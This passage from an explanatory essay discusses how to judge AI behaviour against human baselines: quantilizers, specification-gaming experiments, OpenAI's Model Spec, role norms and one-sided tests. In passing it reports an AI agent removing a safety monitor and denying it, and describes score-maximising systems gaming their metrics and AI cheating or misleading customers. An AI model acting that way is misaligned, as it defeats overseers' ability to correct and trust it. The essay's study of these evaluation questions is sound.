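The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from a person. If people cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous, because the limit holds for any h. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how far each action's probability may rise.

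An AI that stays inside the human range can still cause harm far more often than people do. In an invented example, traders place orders for between 1 and 10,000 shares, with every size equally common. An order for exactly 7,313 shares triggers a software fault that records a huge loss as a huge profit. People trigger the fault once in 10,000 orders. An AI that maximises recorded profit orders 7,313 shares every time, so it causes the loss 10,000 times as often as people do, even though its orders are well inside the middle 95% of human orders. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random among the 100 sizes with the highest recorded profits and trigger the fault once in 100 orders.

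The range can include actions that nobody takes, like the $25 gift that falls between two groups of donors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that human behaviour can't limit the harm from such an action. If people never do something, records of their behaviour contain no evidence about what happens when someone does.

Quantilizers have weaknesses too. A rate of one disaster in 100 would be intolerable for an AI that makes a million decisions, since it could cause 10,000 disasters where people would have caused 100. A larger q lowers the limit on disasters but makes the AI more like an ordinary person and less useful.

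The limit also applies only to harm, not to harm minus benefits. Suppose half of people's actions have an unmeasured cost of $100 and the other half have an unmeasured benefit of $100, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the costly half and lose $100 on average. Carey shows that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

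Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI mentions. Suppose that a market crashes only if a trader places a certain unusual order three days in a row, and that people place this order on one day in 100, independently each day. A person then has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of causing a crash over any three days. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.01 each day might place the order every day and cause a crash every time. Applying q to whole three-day plans would limit the chance to one in 10,000, but the designer would have to know how often people follow each plan.

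The designer also needs accurate probabilities for rare human actions, which are hard to get. By the rule used earlier for blackmail, the designer would have to observe about 30,000 people, none of whom caused a disaster, to be 95% confident that the human rate is below one in 10,000.

A rough substitute for a quantilizer is to draw 100 actions from a model that imitates people and take the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its chance of being chosen is at most 100 times its chance of being drawn once. This method is only as safe as the imitation is accurate. One contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a real quantilizer is an open problem.

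Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. A system that maximised the score leaned over until it fell. Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than score-maximising systems on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

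### Fixed standards and the Model Spec

An evaluator who doesn't want to copy human faults can instead judge an AI by a written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

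Human conduct is part of this standard. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care under the Spec includes following relevant social and professional norms. But the Spec also requires things that few people would do. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section that requires a model to actively support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. Employees rarely help their employer to replace them. An AI that followed this rule perfectly would probably fall outside the range of human behaviour, which is what its developer would want.

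Written standards have their own difficulties. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The company that writes the standard also has a great deal of power. OpenAI still writes the Spec, although it has asked the public where they disagree with it, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a goal of AI that more people can "help shape".

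Writing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. With a fixed standard, we can at least call this a failure without finding out how many people would have done the same.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. That approach keeps part of the humanlike target, but the AI is meant to resemble a good person rather than a typical one.

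### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes standards that depend on the AI's job. A general-purpose assistant should be held to the ideal of an assistant rather than to one person's preferences or to human norms as a whole. Human ratings are still useful as evidence of what the role requires, not as the goal.

Role-based norms can be stricter or looser than everyday norms. People often exaggerate when they talk to friends, but an accountant mustn't exaggerate a client's income. A defence lawyer may have to keep a secret that most people would feel obliged to reveal. Role-based norms also preserve much of the appeal of a humanlike AI, because people already know what to expect from an accountant and the law already covers accountants' mistakes.

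Some AI jobs have no close human equivalent, though. No human adviser has talked privately with millions of people in the same week, so no profession has rules for doing so.

It can also be hard to tell whether an AI has adopted a role's values or only learned to give similar answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models applied the values of different organisations when making decisions. In one domain, models that differed widely in how they reached their decisions were about equally accurate. An evaluator who looked only at the final decisions would have missed these differences, as would any test that compares an AI's answers with people's.

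### One-sided tests and mixed schemes

A one-sided test fails an AI only if it is worse than people. British law similarly requires self-driving vehicles to drive at least as well as careful and competent drivers. The table compares the one-sided test with three other rules for an AI that is told to cheat, assuming that people follow 30% of such instructions.

| How often the AI cheats | Within the human range | Within 10 points of the human rate | No worse than people | Never cheats |
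|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 30% of the time | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Always | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The human range is useless here. Requiring an AI to cheat at the same rate as people is worse, because the honest AI fails. The one-sided rule passes the honest AI and fails the one that always cheats, but it also accepts an AI that cheats as often as people do.

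One-sided tests work only when everyone agrees which direction is worse. More cheating is worse than less, but an AI can be too cautious or too bold, and too quick to agree or too quick to criticise. A rule that compares rates also ignores volume. If a company handles 1,000 insurance claims a year with a 1% error rate, ten customers suffer. If a cheap AI with the same error rate lets the company handle 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 customers suffer.

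Evaluators can combine these approaches. Suppose a shop wants an AI to handle refunds. It could set fixed limits on the most serious matters, so that the AI never lies to customers and always lets staff stop it. For mistakes such as refunding the wrong amount, it could require an error rate no higher than that of trained staff. For judgement calls, such as how generous to be with a return that is two days late, it could accept any decision within the range its experienced staff would make. The shop would also need to watch the total cost, because an AI that always makes the most generous decision in that range would cost more than staff whose decisions vary.

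The fixed limits have to come first, so that human precedent can't excuse breaking them. The shop must also decide which rule covers which behaviour, which is itself a moral choice that people disagree about. For example, an AI might tell a customer that a refund is "already on its way" when it is still in a queue. One manager might consider this a lie and forbid it outright, while another might see it as ordinary politeness and leave it to the AI's judgement.
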